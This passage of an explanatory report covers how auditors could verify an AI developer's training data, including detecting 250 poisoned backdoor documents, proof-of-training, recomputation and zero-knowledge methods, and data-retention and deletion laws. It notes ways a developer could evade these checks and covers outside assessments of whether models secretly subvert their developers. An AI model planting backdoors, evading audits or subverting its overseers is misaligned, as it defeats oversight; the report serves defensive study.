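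*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules for large training runs, describes an arrangement that exposes less, in which the auditor holds only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer loads the files onto a cluster that has no permanent storage and can't communicate with the outside world, and the auditor's tests run there.

The security argument is therefore a good reason to stop auditors from taking a copy of the data, but it doesn't give the developer much reason to discard its own. The developer needs the data for training anyway and can move them to encrypted offline storage afterwards.

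### What a random sample can miss

Auditors who can't examine a whole dataset may want to examine a random part of it. If b of N documents are bad and the auditor draws n at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad document is about

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵇ

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. If a dataset of a billion documents contained that many, a random sample of a million would have only a 22% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, an auditor would need to sample about 12 million. Reading those at one a minute, day and night, would take 23 years, and the auditor would still have to recognise the poisoned documents.

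A full search for a known pattern doesn't depend on chance. A program reading one gigabyte per second can search 1.8 terabytes in half an hour and find every document that contains a given trigger phrase or canary string.

Sampling is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a broken filter left hazardous text in 1% of documents, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor can also check the processing by picking random documents, asking for the raw page behind each one, and running the extraction and filtering again. The developer must commit to the dataset before the auditor picks the sample. Otherwise, it could clean up only the documents the auditor will see.

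### Did the model train on the committed data?

A developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on a different one. In a subtler example from *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, a developer trains first on privately collected data, then on the declared data, and reports truthfully on the second stage.

Choi and colleagues introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that convinces an outsider which data produced a model. In their own version, the developer hands over the data, the code, the settings and regular checkpoints. The random seed for training has to come from the data:

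s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Without this rule, a developer could start from a finished model and choose convenient initial weights or design records that appear to lead to it. Because changing a single bit of one record scrambles the whole order, the developer can't fit the records to a known order.

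The auditor then tests whether the model memorised the declared data at the right time. For a record d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Models predict a record unusually well just after training on it and then gradually forget it, so the record's loss should be unusually low at the first checkpoint after that training. Testing 1% of the records is enough to see the pattern, and the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the auditor can retrain from one checkpoint to the next and compare the resulting weights with the original ones. The two sets need only be close, so ordinary hardware and software will do.

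Choi and colleagues tried this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to a billion. They also simulated several ways of cheating. In one, they joined two separate training runs, and the weights changed abruptly at the join. Blending the checkpoints on either side hid the change, but the blended checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the declared data. The tests also detected cases where the model had skipped as little as 5% of the data in one stretch of training.

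Undisclosed extra data are harder to detect, because an auditor can't test for memorisation of documents they don't have. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% of computer code to one of the 18 stretches in the GPT-2 run, retraining revealed the difference. But an auditor who retrained three stretches at random would have only a one in six chance of including that one. A large addition makes the weights change unusually far, which helps the auditor choose which stretches to retrain, but a modest addition doesn't.

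Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor, a limitation *OPEN-1B* also points out. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist when training starts and so can't determine the seed. An auditor can't use it to check how training treated a model's written reasoning.

### Refereed recomputation

*Verde* describes a way to settle disputes when two parties run the same training program and get different models. A referee with little computing power can find out which party made a mistake, as long as both parties use arithmetic that gives the same bits on every machine.

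Suppose the run has 80,000 steps. Each party sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee finds the first mismatch, which narrows the dispute to 4,000 steps. Both parties repeat only those steps and send 20 new hashes, which narrows it to 200. Further rounds narrow it to 10 steps and then to one. The referee then compares hashes of the individual operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and finds the first one where the parties differ. If they agree on its inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that operation. If they disagree about an input from the starting checkpoint, each has to prove with a hash tree that its version belongs to that checkpoint. In total, each party repeats less than 6% of the run.

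The referee will accept the correct result if at least one party is honest. If both cheat in the same way, their hashes match and there is no dispute. *Verde* requires little computation from the referee, but somebody still has to carry out the second training run. It could suit a regulator that can't train models but can require another company to repeat a run.

On NVIDIA A100 chips, the reproducible arithmetic increased the training time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 67% and the fine-tuning time of an 8-billion-parameter one by 126%. Those tests used a single GPU, a restriction Gensyn later removed for Open-1B.

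### Zero-knowledge proofs

An auditor can use a zero-knowledge proof to check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could prove that training on a committed dataset produced a certain model without revealing the dataset or the model.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how an auditor can check a computation without redoing it. The developer rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the developer must reply with a simple polynomial that fits the earlier replies. A sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds, and a false sum has almost no chance of passing them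 all. For functions such as exponentials, the developer proves that every input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Such a proof is quick for the auditor to check but very slow for the developer to produce, because it has to account for every intermediate value. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single training example took between 122 and 249 seconds on an A100. Making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, and checking the proof took less than four. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at about 1,000 times that of the step itself. At 249 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take 29 days to prove on one chip, not counting the commitments.

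Akgül and colleagues report only 17 to 31 seconds per step, but they don't give the model's size, so the two results aren't comparable. Their system also covers the choice of records for each batch. The developer can publish a seed that lets the auditor work out which records the model used, or keep the choice secret and prove only that every record belongs to the committed hash tree. The developer can also prove that the data stayed within a quota, such as a limit on medical records.

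A proof of fine-tuning begins with an existing model, so it doesn't show what data that model was trained on. It also begins with a finished dataset. Akgül and colleagues attach a hash of the preparation code to each record, but their proof doesn't run that code, so a developer could attach the hash of a strict safety filter to records that never went through it.

Proving all of pretraining still takes far too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take 2.3 years to prove. Open-1B is much larger than VGG-11, so each step would probably take longer.

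Liang and colleagues instead let a developer prove how well the finished model predicts a set of test texts. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't train on them. With 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens, their prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. An auditor could use this to measure the probability a model assigns to a refusal, or to test whether it has memorised a particular document. The proof would reveal little else about the training data. It also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the released model.

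Similar proofs could show that an evaluation transcript came from the model the developer committed to. Xia and colleagues list a system from the vendor Attestable that proves 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. At that speed, proving a 1,000-token transcript would take about 19 seconds.

### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement that includes the program's hash. An auditor could use this statement to confirm that the developer ran the declared filter or training code unchanged. This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. When Akgül and colleagues ran their sampling and recording code in an isolated area, training took 3% to 6% longer, although most of the numerical data stayed outside that area.

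They argue that secure hardware alone can't establish which data a developer used, because the signed statement identifies the program but not the files it read. The program would also have to hash every file it reads and include the root hash in the statement.

The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's isolation. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract the secret keys that Intel's SGX processors used to sign such statements. Anyone with those keys could sign a false statement. This technology is hard to rely on in an audit because the company with a motive to cheat usually has the machines in its own building and can physically tamper with them.

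### Would these methods catch 250 extra documents?

Suppose a developer commits to a clean dataset but secretly adds 250 poisoned documents during training. The methods differ in whether they would catch this, and in how large a model researchers have tried them on:

| Method | Largest model tested | Would it catch the extra documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data | 1 billion parameters | Probably not |
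| Exact replay of single steps, as for Open-1B | 1.6 billion | Yes, if someone replays an affected step |
| Refereed recomputation | 8 billion (fine-tuning) | Yes, if an honest second party repeats the run |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion (fine-tuning) | Yes, if the proof covers every step |
| Secure hardware | Model size not reported | Yes, if the program hashes everything it reads and nobody has broken the chip |

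If the 250 documents were in the committed dataset from the start, the developer would pass all five checks. The auditor would have to find the documents by searching the stored copy or rerunning the pipeline from the raw pages.

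## What must developers keep for auditors, and what must they delete?

An auditor can search a stored dataset or rerun a pipeline only if the developer still has the data. The main AI safety rules in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to keep documents, such as descriptions of their tests, rather than the underlying data. Privacy law, court settlements and criminal law can force a developer to delete part of a training dataset.

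In the EU, developers of the most capable models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues drafted its safety chapter in 2025. California's SB 53 became law the same year, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In May 2026, an Illinois senator filed *Amendment to Senate Bill 315*, a version of the bill with yearly audits from 2028.

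| Rules | What the developer must keep | For how long | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | 10 years after release | Chosen evaluators can test the model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Full versions of documents it published with redactions | 5 years in California, with similar rules in New York | Read the published versions |
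| Illinois's SB 315, as amended in May 2026 | The full audit report | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | One auditor a year can see all "reasonably necessary" materials |

### The EU code asks for consistent results

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines reproducibility as the ability to get "consistent" evaluation results from the same data, methods, code and conditions. An auditor's rerun can therefore differ from the original by ordinary statistical variation. The definition applies only to evaluations, so it sets no standard for rebuilding a training dataset.

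Under the Code, a developer can show that an evaluation is reproducible by having an independent group repeat it, or by giving enough of the test data, code and documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Code also lists a successful peer review and the use of public tools and technical standards as examples of suitable evidence, so a developer might call an evaluation reproducible even though nobody has rerun it.

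Before releasing a model, the developer must send the AI Office a report with the results of all relevant evaluations. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one. If a model fails 2% of a test's items, five random samples will contain no failures about 90% of the time, since

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

The AI Office can ask for more samples. With 149, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer must also hand over any individual transcript that makes a real difference to understanding a risk.

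To answer a later request for more samples, the developer needs to have stored the original transcripts. But the ten-year retention rule covers only written descriptions of the model's architecture, how it fits into larger systems, the evaluations and their results, and the safety measures. It doesn't list transcripts, test environments or training data. The Code requires developers to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, so it allows for deletion, and the model itself may not last ten years. Once the weights are deleted, an auditor could read how the developer tested the model but couldn't test it again.

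The Code lists filtering training data as an example of a safety measure. A developer who relies on a filter must therefore keep a detailed description of it for ten years. The description's usefulness to an auditor depends on what "detailed" means. An auditor could not check the filter from a description that left out its threshold, for instance.

For serious incidents, such as a death or a major security breach, the developer must keep its documentation for at least five years. The drafters explain that the relevant information may already be lost or overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident, so the developer has to start recording it beforehand. The same argument applies to training data. If a backdoor is discovered two years after a model's release, investigators will want to search the exact dataset, but the storage tool's routine clean-up may already have deleted it.

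The Code requires broader access to models. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, including its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. They are exempt if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Evaluators can use this access to repeat an evaluation and compare the rates, but not to check which documents the model trained on.

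### The EU's powers to demand more

The Code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, they name the large public datasets they used and list the websites that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10% of domains. Readers can see from the list whether a site was a major source, but they can't rebuild the dataset from it, because it doesn't show which pages the developer downloaded, when, or which ones the filters removed. *RedPajama* had to guess at such details.

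Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand the documents and other information it needs. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can request access to the model for that evaluation through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

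Those provisions don't mention training datasets. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do give authorities a way to access the training, validation and testing data. The Commission could argue that its general power to demand necessary information also covers a chatbot's training data. Even if it won, it could get only the data the developer still had.

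### California and New York mostly regulate documents

SB 53 and the RAISE Act place most of their duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted information for five years.

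Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. A company could comply by publishing a summary of its assessments without keeping the test items, the model's answers or the software that scored them.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. To make the tests replicable, a developer would probably have needed to save its prompts, scoring rules and memory limits.

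Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments and signed the final version in March 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final requirements for frameworks and transparency reports use California's language. Neither Wiley's summary nor Gluck's comparison lists a duty in New York or California to keep replicable test records, so the amendments very probably removed that duty from New York's bill.

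The duty could return in another form, because a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can issue regulations that add reporting or publication requirements. Those requirements could cover the details of each test.

Developers can also bind themselves through their own frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its framework, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. If a company's framework promised to keep a snapshot of every released model's training data for five years, deleting one early could be a violation. But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification.

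California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI developers in general, whatever their revenue. They must post a public summary of their training datasets that covers the sources, the approximate size, when they collected the data and whether they cleaned it. Like the EU summary, it contains too little detail for a rerun.

Two other Californian proposals from 2025 concern who checks AI systems. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify models as meeting safety standards. Both would affect how far the public could trust an audit, but auditors would still need the data.

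### What an Illinois auditor could see

Under the Illinois General Assembly's May 2026 text, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for catastrophic risks and follows it. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result.

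The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to filter out text about biological weapons. The auditor could reasonably argue that checking this requires the dataset, the filter and a list of what the filter removed. But the amendment doesn't list datasets among these materials or require developers to keep them. Audits are annual, so a developer could finish training a model eleven months before the auditor arrives.

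To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor work on its premises. The auditor could still rerun a pipeline there on the developer's machines. A complete ban on notes would be a bigger problem, because the auditor needs to take away at least the dataset's root hash to check that the developer shows the same data the next year. The hash reveals practically nothing about the contents, so the developer has little reason to forbid the auditor from recording it.

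The auditor's report must describe the methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a suitably redacted copy. Readers should be able to tell from it whether the auditor reran anything or only read policies and interviewed staff. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. That retention period doesn't apply to the files the auditor examined, so a second auditor might be unable to check the first one's work.

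The amendment also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This gives an honest developer a reason to keep its data, since the exact dataset would be good evidence that it filtered out what it claimed. A dishonest developer has a reason to delete its data, and only a specific duty to keep the data would remove that incentive.

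### How much of OpenAI's training can Apollo assess?

Some developers have voluntarily offered outsiders more than these laws require. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against the people who develop or use them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model isn't enough, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using the model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026.

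OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo and three other organisations as the first assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six would work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims OpenAI wanted Apollo to assess: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

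For the first stage, OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints, "relevant" training data and evaluation results, and records of training interventions. It also promised access to researchers, along with the tools and computing power for independent tests.

By early December, the two sides were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said that discussions were continuing. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements. The safety group Nightingale sided with Apollo and said the access was not enough to assess the claims.

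Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI planned to widen the access later. Neither statement identifies the part of training in question, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the agreement. Apollo's practical complaint is easier to assess. If Apollo can see only one part of one model's training, it can't verify a claim that training in general gave models no incentive for subversion. A released model may have gone through many training runs. If one run in ten had a faulty reward, an assessor who saw one run picked at random would miss the fault nine times out of ten. If the developer picked the run, the assessor couldn't calculate the chance of missing the fault.

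The words "selected" and "relevant" made a dispute like this likely. OpenAI and Apollo could have attached a list of every training run behind the model, with hashes of the datasets and reward code, and marked which ones Apollo could open. That would have made clear what OpenAI had offered, though they might still have disagreed about whether it was enough.

A narrow assessment is reasonable if the claim is equally narrow. METR, another of the four assessors, agreed to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, stored attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Transluce said it had less access than an employee, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says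 OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and report when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Readers may never see the evidence, but they should at least learn which questions Apollo couldn't answer.

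### Duties to delete

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data in several situations, such as when the company no longer needs it. Companies also must not keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than their purpose requires. A raw copy of the web contains a lot of personal data, so a developer in Europe needs a legal justification for storing one for years.

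One exception to the right of erasure covers data that a company must keep under EU or member state law. A clear duty in the AI Act to preserve training data could therefore justify keeping a record that someone wants erased. A voluntary code or an Illinois law can't create such a duty. The five-year rule for incident records in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defers to other EU law, applying "without prejudice" to it. Other exceptions cover legal claims and some scientific research, but whether a safety audit fits either depends on the case.

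Court settlements can also require deletion. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated copies of their books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. The settlement exempts files that Anthropic must preserve as evidence under other legal obligations. If a pipeline had used the files as inputs, nobody could rerun it from the beginning once they were destroyed. An auditor might find more while a related lawsuit still required Anthropic to keep the files than a year later.

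Some material is unlikely to qualify for an audit exception. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the list of about five billion images, included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it and in August 2024 published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 2,236 links removed. That is about 0.00004% of the list, so overall statistics would barely distinguish the two versions. But the exact dataset behind a model trained on the original can't be rebuilt from the new version, and nobody should try to restore the missing images, because possessing them is a crime in most countries.

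Regulators sometimes order a company to delete the model too. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such orders are still unusual, and in most cases the company deletes a record from storage but keeps using the model trained on it. Claims about that model's training then depend on a record that nobody can read.

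### What a rerun can show after a deletion

Let I be the raw records, D the deleted ones and F a deterministic filter that judges each record separately. Then

F(I − D) = F(I) − D

Running the filter on the remaining records gives the original output minus the deleted records. The auditor can check this with a list of hashes of the original output.

Suppose a filter kept 900,000 of a developer's 1,000,000 documents. The developer later deleted 200 of the raw documents for legal reasons, including 180 that had passed the filter. A rerun should produce 899,820 documents, all on the original list. The other 180 hashes on the list should match the developer's record of deletions. If 430 hashes are missing from the rerun, 250 of them need another explanation, such as poisoned documents that someone added after filtering.

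This doesn't work for steps that compare or count records, because a deletion can bring back near-duplicates or make room for extra documents. The auditor then has to compare the rerun with the stored list and work out which new documents the deletions can explain.

Deletions also interrupt an exact replay of training, because the auditor can't repeat a step without its text. Suppose Gensyn had to delete 1,000 of Open-1B's training documents, each used in one randomly chosen step. About 1.2% of the 80,957 steps would lose text. But to check any step, the auditor has to replay training from the checkpoint before it, up to a hundred steps earlier, and can't continue past a step with missing text. Only about 57% of the steps could therefore still be checked.

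To avoid most of this loss, the developer can replay the affected stretches before deleting the documents, and save a checkpoint just after each affected step. The auditor can then restart from these checkpoints and check everything except the affected steps. At 12 bytes per parameter, for the weights and two running averages, each checkpoint of Open-1B would take up about 19 gigabytes, and all of them together would take up about 19 terabytes.

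A claim that something was absent from the data is harder to verify when documents are missing. If 180 training documents are gone, the auditor can search the rest for hazardous text or test questions and report that the search couldn't cover those 180. The gap probably matters little for a claim about broad knowledge of biological weapons, but it can matter a lot for a claim that nobody planted a backdoor.

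A dishonest developer could also use deletion rules as cover, by removing the poisoned documents and claiming that their owners had asked for it. The auditor should therefore ask for the date and legal reason for each deletion, and compare them with the requests the developer received. A privacy regulator or an outside lawyer could confirm a sample of the requests without giving the auditor anyone's personal details.

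### Hashes, placeholders and sealed copies

The easiest remedy is to keep the hash of each deleted record. If the dataset is hashed as a tree, the root will still match the one the developer published, and the auditor can see how many records are missing and where they were. If an author later produces the exact text of a deleted document, the auditor can hash it and confirm that it was in the dataset.

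But a hash can reveal personal data to someone who can guess the record. Suppose a record contains only a person's name and date of birth. Someone who knows the name and the record's format can hash it with each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century and see which result matches, which takes a computer less than a second. European privacy regulators therefore often treat a hash of personal data as personal data, and a person's right to erasure may extend to it.

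Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents such guessing. When the developer deletes the record, it can also destroy the random number. The hash still holds the record's place in the tree, but nobody can use it to test a guess. Destroying the number to fully protect the person in the record also means nobody can confirm what the record said, so an author who comes forward with the original text can't prove to the auditor that the developer used it.

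Some pipelines join documents and cut the result into blocks of fixed length. If the developer replaces a deleted document with a placeholder that has the same number of tokens, the later blocks don't shift. The placeholder reveals the document's length, which is rarely sensitive.

Before deleting anything, the developer can also let an independent examiner search the records and sign a statement of the results. For example, the examiner might confirm that none of the 180 documents contained a blocklisted term, a canary string or a question from a certain test. The statement doesn't need to include any of the documents' text. But once the records are deleted, nobody can search them for a trigger phrase that someone discovers later.

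A sealed copy would keep that option open. The developer encrypts the records and gives the key to a court or regulator, which releases it only for an approved audit. The GDPR still applies to the encrypted records, because someone can decrypt them and storing them counts as processing. A sealed copy therefore needs the same legal justification as an open one, although strict limits on its use could make that easier to argue. Keeping one would breach a settlement that orders the destruction of all copies, unless the settlement made an exception. Developers can't keep even a sealed copy of child abuse images, but they can search their datasets for known images using hashes that child protection organisations already hold.
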